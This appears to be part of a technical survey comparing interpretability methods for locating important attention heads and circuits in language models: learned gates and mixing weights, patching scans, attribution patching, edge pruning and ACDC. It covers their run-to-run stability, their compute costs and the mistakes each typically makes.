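The gates are still more consistent than chance. About 25.6% of heads facilitate syntax in a typical run. If each run picked these heads at random, 95% of heads would facilitate syntax at least once in ten runs, but only 68 to 73% do in the four models. For mathematics, random picking would make only 0.2% of heads facilitate in all ten runs, but 18 to 38% do. A facilitating head is much more likely to keep its label across mathematics runs than across syntax runs.

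Nam and colleagues attribute the variation to the models. If several overlapping sets of heads can each do the task, different runs can find different sets, and each set may be correct. When they compared gates with activation patching, they therefore trained the gates 10 or 20 times and used each head's highest facilitation score. But adding runs can raise a head's highest score and never lower it, and more than two thirds of heads facilitate syntax in at least one run. The share of runs in which a head facilitates is a better guide to its importance than its highest score.

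### Many settings that fit equally well

The toy circuit in which either head suffices shows how several sets of weights can all be right. With weights $a$ and $b$ on two heads, performance is $a+b-ab$, and the shortfall from perfect performance is

$$\mathcal L=(1-a)(1-b)$$

The loss is zero whenever either weight is 1, so (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) all fit perfectly. Yet we would draw different conclusions from them about which head matters.

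When both weights start at 0.5, gradient descent gives a reasonable answer. The slopes are $-(1-b)$ for $a$ and $-(1-a)$ for $b$, so both weights rise together toward 1.

A small difference between the heads can overturn this result. If using head B also does slight harm, adding $0.02\,b$ to the loss, the slope for $b$ becomes $-(1-a)+0.02$. Both weights still rise while $a$ is below 0.98. Once $a$ passes 0.98, the slope for $b$ becomes positive, and B's weight falls toward 0 if training lasts long enough. B ends with a weight near 0 and A with a weight near 1, even though B could do the task almost as well alone, with a loss of 0.02 instead of 0. If A did the slight harm instead of B, the weights would be reversed. In real training, chance differences between the sampled questions could also determine which head gets the high weight.

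Head A still belongs to a set that works, but its high weight does not show that A is necessary or that B is unimportant.

Real models have alternatives like these. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) learned on-off masks over the connections between components of GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After finding one set of connections that did the task, they trained again with a penalty on reusing them. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each was 100% accurate with everything else switched off. They also found a set of just three connections, and could still find other good sets after excluding any one of the three.

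Unlike in the toy circuit, removing either set from the full GPT-2 model cut accuracy to about 46%, roughly the level of guessing, even though most of the other set was still there. The training objective encouraged this by favouring sets whose removal breaks the task. An ablation test can therefore confirm that a set matters without showing that it is the only one that does.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found similar alternatives among the neurons of three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as who is the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. Patching 12 neurons with their values from the question about the main character often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets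 with no neurons in common could each change it alone. These alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that structurally different circuits may still perform the same computation, based on Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. If so, a researcher might correctly describe how a model does a task while naming only one of several groups of heads that can do it.

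### How Adam can make a small effect look decisive

The optimizer also affects how extreme a weight becomes, because Adam rescales each head's slope by its usual size. The following is a calculation from SITE's training settings, not an experimental finding. Adam changes a head's score by

$$z_h\leftarrow z_h-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_h}{\sqrt{\hat v_h}+\epsilon}$$

where $\hat m_h$ is a running average of the head's slopes, $\hat v_h$ is a running average of their squares, $\eta$ is the learning rate (0.2 for SITE) and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant.

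The consistency of a head's slope affects its score more than the slope's size does. Suppose head A's slope is −0.001 on every question, while head B's slope averages −0.05 but varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ratio of the average to the root mean square is 1 for A and about 0.1 for B. Early in training, A's score therefore rises by 0.2 per step and B's by an average of 0.02, although B's average slope is 50 times as steep.

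Chu and colleagues described a related effect in architecture search when they compared two penalties that push weights away from 0.5. One was weak near 0.5 and grew stronger further out, which gave the weights time to move back and forth. The other pushed equally hard everywhere and quickly drove the weights to 0 or 1. Even without a penalty, Adam can push weights with nearly constant strength when the gradient is small but steady.

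Chance could also produce extreme weights. SITE's training draws one question per step, so the slope for a head with no average effect may change sign at random. Over 400 steps, the head's score would then follow a random walk. Random steps of 0.2 would typically leave the score about $0.2\times\sqrt{400}=4$ from its starting point. The sigmoid flattens as the score moves away from zero, so 3 is probably more realistic, but even a score of 3 gives a weight of 0.95. About half of the heads with no average effect would end above 0.5, and SITE also selects about half of all heads.

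Chance probably doesn't explain most of SITE's extreme weights. A random walk of this kind would leave perhaps 40 to 50% of weights between 0.1 and 0.9, but Park and colleagues describe the learned weights as nearly binary, so many heads must have had fairly consistent slopes. A weight near 1 is therefore reasonable evidence that the embedding helps in that head, but weak evidence that it helps a lot.

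### Checks that would support the inference

Retraining SITE's weights with different seeds would show how many of them depend on chance. If chance alone determined a head's weight, two runs would put it on the same side of 0.5 only half the time. Very different weights could give the same accuracy, so the small spread in accuracy that Park and colleagues report (a standard deviation of 0.19 points over three seeds on the function-vector tasks) doesn't show that the weights are stable.

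The training examples and the wording of the prompts should vary too. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) used gradient attribution to find circuits on resampled data. The circuits had an average Jaccard overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) of 0.561, so methods that don't learn weights can be unstable too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that different prompt templates tend to activate different circuits. Combining many runs can help. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between seeds for its combined circuits, though in image classifiers.

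Agreement between runs isn't enough by itself to show that a large weight marks an important head, because a biased method can produce the same error every time. When Chu and colleagues ran DARTS with four seeds, skip connections accumulated in all four runs.

Nam and colleagues fit their gates twice, once with a penalty favouring open gates and once with a penalty favouring closed ones. This method could be adapted to SITE's mixing weights. A head whose weight is high in one fit and low in the other has too little effect to outweigh the penalty. Comparing the fits would recover some of the information about size that Adam removes, because Adam rescales the slope only after the task's part and the penalty's part are added. The larger part therefore still determines which way the weight moves. Trying several penalty strengths would give a rough ranking of effects.

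Random vectors are a control for how much training can achieve without task information, but they may not resemble a head's normal outputs. Embeddings from an unrelated task, with newly trained weights, would be a closer control.

An experiment by Yavuz shows why the choice of control matters. Zeroing 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen model reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The selected neurons also mattered on new questions. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same across questions. The neurons were important to performance, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

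To test whether the learned weights track importance, a researcher can choose heads by their weights on the training questions, ablate them in the unmodified model, and measure accuracy on held-out questions. The comparison should include sets of low-weight heads and random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. If the weights track importance, ablating heads with larger weights should reduce accuracy more. Since SITE's largest weights are nearly tied, the researcher should compare several groups within the top half, as well as the top half with the bottom half. Heads should be ablated both singly and in groups, in case some are interchangeable.

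## Learned weights and one-at-a-time scans compared

Learned weights and the gradient-based scans start from the same gradient and can be written in the same notation. Let $w_h$ be the share of a head's output $o_h$ that is replaced by a vector $r_h$, so the output becomes $\tilde o_h=(1-w_h)\,o_h+w_h\,r_h$. In SITE, $r_h$ is the task embedding and $w_h$ is the mixing weight $\alpha_h$, while in causal head gating, $r_h$ is the zero vector and $w_h$ is $1-G_h$.

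### The same slope at different points

When every $w_h$ is 0, the model runs normally, and the slope of the loss for one weight is

$$\left.\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_h}\right|_{w=0}=(r_h-o_h)^\top\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial o_h}$$

This is the attribution-patching estimate of how the loss changes when $r_h$ replaces the head's output. If SITE started with every mixing weight at 0, its first gradient would therefore consist of every head's attribution-patching score. With gates, the same starting point is $G_h=1$ for every head. Michel and colleagues' importance score is the absolute value of the slope there, averaged over examples. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) adapted that score in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, using outputs from a corrupted prompt as the replacement. They noted that the result equals attribution patching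 apart from the absolute value.

Gate training, by contrast, keeps the signs of the slopes. If the slope for a gate is +0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, Michel and colleagues' score is 0.5, but in gate training the slopes cancel and do not move the gate.

An actual patch adds up the same slope along the whole way from 0 to 1, with the other weights still at 0:

$$\mathcal L(w_h=1)-\mathcal L(w_h=0)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_h}\,dw_h$$

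Attribution patching assumes that the slope at the start holds all the way.

The 1,024 weights can be treated as coordinates in a 1,024-dimensional cube, where each corner is a definite set of replaced heads. A patching scan starts at one corner and visits its 1,024 neighbours. Attribution patching estimates the loss at those neighbours from the slopes at that corner. SITE starts at the centre of the cube, so its first step uses slopes from a model in which every head is half replaced, and each later step measures the slopes again at a new point. Attention head reweighting starts from the intact model instead. Its first update uses the slopes behind Michel and colleagues' score, but keeps their signs.

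The toy model with a third head shows what the later steps can add. Its performance is $0.9(a+b-ab)+0.1c$. Keeping the two heads with the highest patching scores selects A and B and gives a performance of 0.9. Suppose gradient descent instead learns all three weights, starting from 0.5, with a penalty of 0.05 per unit of weight. The weight of C rises to 1 because its benefit of 0.1 exceeds the penalty. The weights of A and B rise together to about 0.94, where the benefit of raising either one further equals the penalty. This balance is unstable because if A's weight becomes slightly larger, B becomes less useful and its weight falls, which makes A more useful still. The weights then end at 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, which gives a performance of 1.0. Without the penalty, all three weights would go to 1, and the result would not identify a best pair.

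### What each method costs

The table shows how many model runs are needed to score 1,024 heads for one task. The scans use the prompt counts from Todd and colleagues' design, and SITE uses Park and Rhee's training settings.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head, 25 prompts | 25,625 | 0 |
| Patching each head, 25 prompts | 25,725 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, 25 prompts | 125 | 25 |
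| SITE, 400 training steps | up to 1,250 | 400 |

SITE runs 50 forward passes for the task embeddings, 400 for training and up to 800 to check the validation loss. Even if a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, SITE needs the equivalent of about 2,050 forward passes, a twelfth of what the patching scan needs. The gap widens in larger models. Patching all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B would take 128,000 runs, while SITE would still take 400 training steps.

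Researchers can reuse a scan, however. Todd and colleagues used one list of heads for every task. For a model with 1,024 heads, their 18-task design takes as much compute as training SITE on about 226 tasks. Attribution patching takes far less compute than either, so learned weights are faster only than scans that rerun the model for every head.

Park and colleagues measured total running time for Llama-3.1-8B on one task, news classification, with a single NVIDIA A6000 GPU. The totals include preparation.

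| Method | 1,000 test prompts | 10,000 test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 15.7 min | 156.7 min |
| SITE | 22.0 min | 172.0 min |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 24.8 min | 248.4 min |
| I2CL | 29.9 min | 178.7 min |
| MTV | 41.9 min | 328.8 min |
| Function vectors | 269.8 min | 411.2 min |

Function vectors take about 254 minutes longer than prompting without examples, whether there are 1,000 test prompts or 10,000. The scan takes nearly all of that time, and adding the vector to the model afterwards takes almost none. SITE takes 5.3 minutes to prepare, compared with 6.2 for LoRA. By these figures, SITE becomes faster than ten-example prompting after about 650 questions, and function vectors do after about 28,000. MTV's times are less informative because Park and colleagues trace them to an inefficient loop in its original code. After they fixed the loop, MTV was only slightly slower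 than SITE.

### SITE against function vectors

On the 57 function-vector tasks, SITE scored 90.02% with Llama-3.1-8B and function vectors scored 33.16%. The two methods differ in more than how they choose heads, and those other differences could produce most of the gap. These scores therefore don't establish that learned weights pick better heads than a patching scan does.

The function vector baseline adds a vector at a single layer, about a third of the way up the model, while SITE changes the outputs of heads in every layer. Park and colleagues also ran the baseline with the settings published for another model, Llama-2-7B, because it has the same number of layers and heads as the model they were testing.

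Results on individual tasks suggest that these settings suited some tasks but not others. In the first version of the paper, function vectors scored 99.1% at choosing the first of three words and 92.9% at capitalizing a word. They scored 2.2% at translating English into French and 0.0% at classifying news, while ten-example prompts scored 81.7% and 79.1% on those two tasks. Gaps this large could come from a poor choice of heads or from adding the vector at the wrong layer.

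The largest difference is probably that SITE fits 1,024 weights to the task's answers, while function vectors involve no training on them. SITE still reached 82.90% with random vectors in place of the task embeddings, so about 50 of the 57 points between the two methods remain when the inserted vectors contain no task information. A fairer test of head selection would choose the heads with the highest patching scores, matching the number in SITE's rounded set, and replace their outputs with task embeddings as SITE does.

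### Gates against patching scores

Nam and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly, by checking whether gating identifies the heads that patching finds. They call the patching procedure causal mediation analysis because it measures how much of a prompt's effect on the answer passes through one component. They think patching rarely flags a head that doesn't matter but misses many that do, while gating finds more of the heads that matter but also flags more that don't. They therefore expected heads flagged by patching to have high facilitation scores, but didn't expect every head with a high facilitation score to have a high patching score.

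They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and two groups of tasks. The first group was six of Todd and colleagues' tasks. On these, they flagged a head if its patching effect was more than three standard deviations above the mean. The second group required the model to continue abstract patterns such as ABA ("flow, Started, flow") and ABB ("flow, Started, Started"). Earlier work had found three kinds of heads for these patterns, which represent the words as abstract symbols, infer which symbol comes next, and retrieve the matching word, respectively.

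The flagged heads had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest, both for the function-vector tasks ($t(23.05)=8.52$, $p<10^{-8}$) and for the patterns ($t(53.77)=11.18$, $p<10^{-15}$). The t-statistic is the difference between the average scores of the flagged heads and the rest, divided by the standard error of that difference.

The facilitation score in these tests is each head's highest from 10 training runs per function-vector task, or 20 per pattern task. This raises the scores of both flagged and unflagged heads. A head that facilitates in half of all runs will almost certainly do so at least once in 10, but a head that facilitates in a tenth of runs has a 65% chance, and an 88% chance in 20 runs. Taking the maximum therefore tends to hide differences between heads and would not by itself create the gap that Nam and colleagues found. However, the gap shows only that flagged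 heads tend to take part in some set that works. They might still have low gates in a typical run. The tests also compare averages, so they can't show how many unflagged heads scored just as high.

### Contests over which connections to keep

In most direct comparisons of learned masks and scans, researchers select edges, which are connections from the output of one head or MLP to the input of a later one. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and about 32,000 edges. Researchers keep a set of edges, called a circuit, and replace the values passed along all the others, usually with values from a corrupted prompt. The best comparison over heads is still Li, Cotterell and Sachan's work on BERT, in which learned scores preserved far more accuracy than gradient scores when 24 heads were left.

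Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, an edge search that works from the model's output back toward its input, removing one edge at a time. If a removal barely changes the model's predictions, the edge stays out for all later tests. Unlike a one-at-a-time scan, ACDC therefore accounts for earlier removals, though it never reconsiders an edge. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with Michel and colleagues' gradient score and with subnetwork probing, a 2021 method that learns a mask. Both of those methods select components, such as heads and MLPs, rather than edges.

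The test was whether each method recovered circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand. The scores below measure how well each method separated components inside the known circuit from those outside it. A score of 1 is perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

| Method and replacement value | Which of two people | Later year | Python documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, corrupted prompt | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.950 |
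| Subnetwork probing, corrupted prompt | 0.842 | 0.827 | 0.928 |
| Gradient score, corrupted prompt | 0.668 | 0.642 | 0.881 |
| ACDC, zero | 0.458 | 0.887 | 0.837 |
| Subnetwork probing, zero | 0.605 | 0.134 | 0.420 |

With corrupted prompts, ACDC did slightly better than the learned masks of subnetwork probing, and both beat the gradient score. In these runs, the objective for ACDC and subnetwork probing was to match the full model's predictions. When the objective was each task's own score instead, subnetwork probing was slightly ahead on all three tasks. Replacing outputs with zero changed the results far more than the choice between these two methods did. The known circuits are also an imperfect standard, since the people who found them may have included unnecessary edges and missed important ones.

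Conmy and colleagues also ran the methods on networks with scrambled weights, which contain no real circuit for the task. When removed components were replaced with zeros, subnetwork probing and the gradient score still found sets of components that improved the match with the network's output. Subnetwork probing also did so to some extent when the replacements came from corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. SITE's success with random vectors suggests a similar risk.

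Later masks, which select edges directly, did much better. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gave every edge a weight between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal value with its value on a corrupted prompt. The weights were trained as hard concrete gates and rounded at the end. The next table compares circuits that keep 3.4% of GPT-2 Small's edges, on sentences about two people in 30 wordings. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, so lower is better. Choosing between the two names at random gives 0.69.

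| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Attribution patching did no better with 500 times as many examples, so a shortage of data can't explain its errors. It scores each edge with a linear estimate that doesn't account for which other edges will be missing. On easier tasks, with a single wording or only "he" and "she" as likely answers, all three methods performed similarly when the circuits were large. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that simple estimates are good enough for these tasks.

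The measure favours Edge Pruning somewhat, because its training minimizes the same divergence. But Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated every method on separate test examples, and Edge Pruning also found the exact circuits in two small transformers that they had compiled from known programs. Its main drawback is memory use. They needed 32 H100 GPUs to run it on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges.

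That larger experiment bears on Nam and colleagues' attempt to separate learning from examples and following instructions. Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for instruction prompts and another for example prompts, on a task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". The instruction circuit had 1,041 edges and the example circuit 1,464, and they shared 653. On instruction prompts, the example circuit scored 75.75% and the full model 82.00%. Nam and colleagues had found gates that, on some tasks, disable one ability and largely spare the other. These results can both hold if the two kinds of prompt share the components that carry out a task and differ in a smaller set that identifies it. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and Nam and colleagues trained their gates specifically to find differences.

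In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) also learned masks over edges in GPT-2 Small. For the two-person sentences, they found a circuit with 385 edges and a divergence of 0.220. ACDC needed about twice as many edges to reach the same divergence.

Optimal ablation uses gradient descent to find the constant vector that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. Other replacements can do damage both by removing information and by feeding misleading information to later layers. For the median head or MLP, the loss from optimal ablation was only 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, so most of the damage in those scans came from the misleading replacement. The choice of replacement also changed how components ranked. The rank correlation with replacement from a corrupted prompt was 0.907 for optimal ablation,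 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation could make a head that conveys only which task to perform look dispensable. Li and Janson fit the constant that replaces the head's output to one task, so the constant can supply the task's identity even though it can't depend on the question. Replacing the head's output with its average over few-shot prompts has the same problem.

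*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares many such methods on common tests and reports that attribution methods and learned masks find the best circuits. It accepts circuits or importance scores, covers both components and edges, and measures how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the full model's behaviour. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the benchmark's two strongest attribution methods are edge attribution patching and a version that averages gradients over several points between the corrupted and normal inputs. The second better approximates the effect of an actual patch because it accounts for how the gradient changes between the two inputs. The 2026 paper replaced the gradient calculation in both methods with a rule called RelP and reports that it works well for edges in Llama 3.1.

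Attribution does better in the benchmark results than in Bhaskar and colleagues' table, perhaps because the improved versions correct part of the linear estimate's error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two additions worked particularly well in a competition held on the benchmark: combining several methods, and filtering out components with unstable effects. Both could be applied to learned head weights, whose values also vary between runs.

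### Which method for which question

A study can need both approaches. Zou and colleagues learned a mask over 32 heads together to find the heads that influence whether a model reports a change to its internal state. They then looked for the heads that determine which position it reports by patching heads one at a time and measuring the loss in accuracy. Most heads had almost no effect, but one head in Llama-3.1-8B and two each in the Qwen and Gemma models had large effects, all within a single later layer of each model. When the researchers redirected those heads' attention to another position, that position became the most common answer, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. A one-at-a-time scan is enough when one or two heads have large effects of their own, but it is a poor guide when the effect is spread across dozens of heads.

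| Question | Method | Data needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the intact model need this head? | Single-head ablation | Prompts with known answers | Misses heads that others can replace |
| Can this head alone restore the behaviour? | Patching scan | Working prompts and matching corrupted ones | Misses heads that work only together |
| Which heads are worth patching? | Attribution patching | As for patching, plus access to gradients | Underestimates some heads with large effects |
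| Where does inserting task information improve answers? | SITE | 30 to 50 labelled examples per task | Gives high weights to heads with tiny effects or no task information |
| Which heads can do the task together? | Causal head gating, several runs | Prompts with target texts, no matching pairs | Finds one of several possible sets |
| Which $k$ heads have the largest joint effect? | Mask with a fixed number of heads | Two runs to patch between | Can miss pairs when both heads start outside the set |
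| Which connections reproduce the behaviour? | Learned edge mask | Prompts with matching corrupted ones, and much more memory | Finds a circuit that matches the output but may misrepresent the computation |
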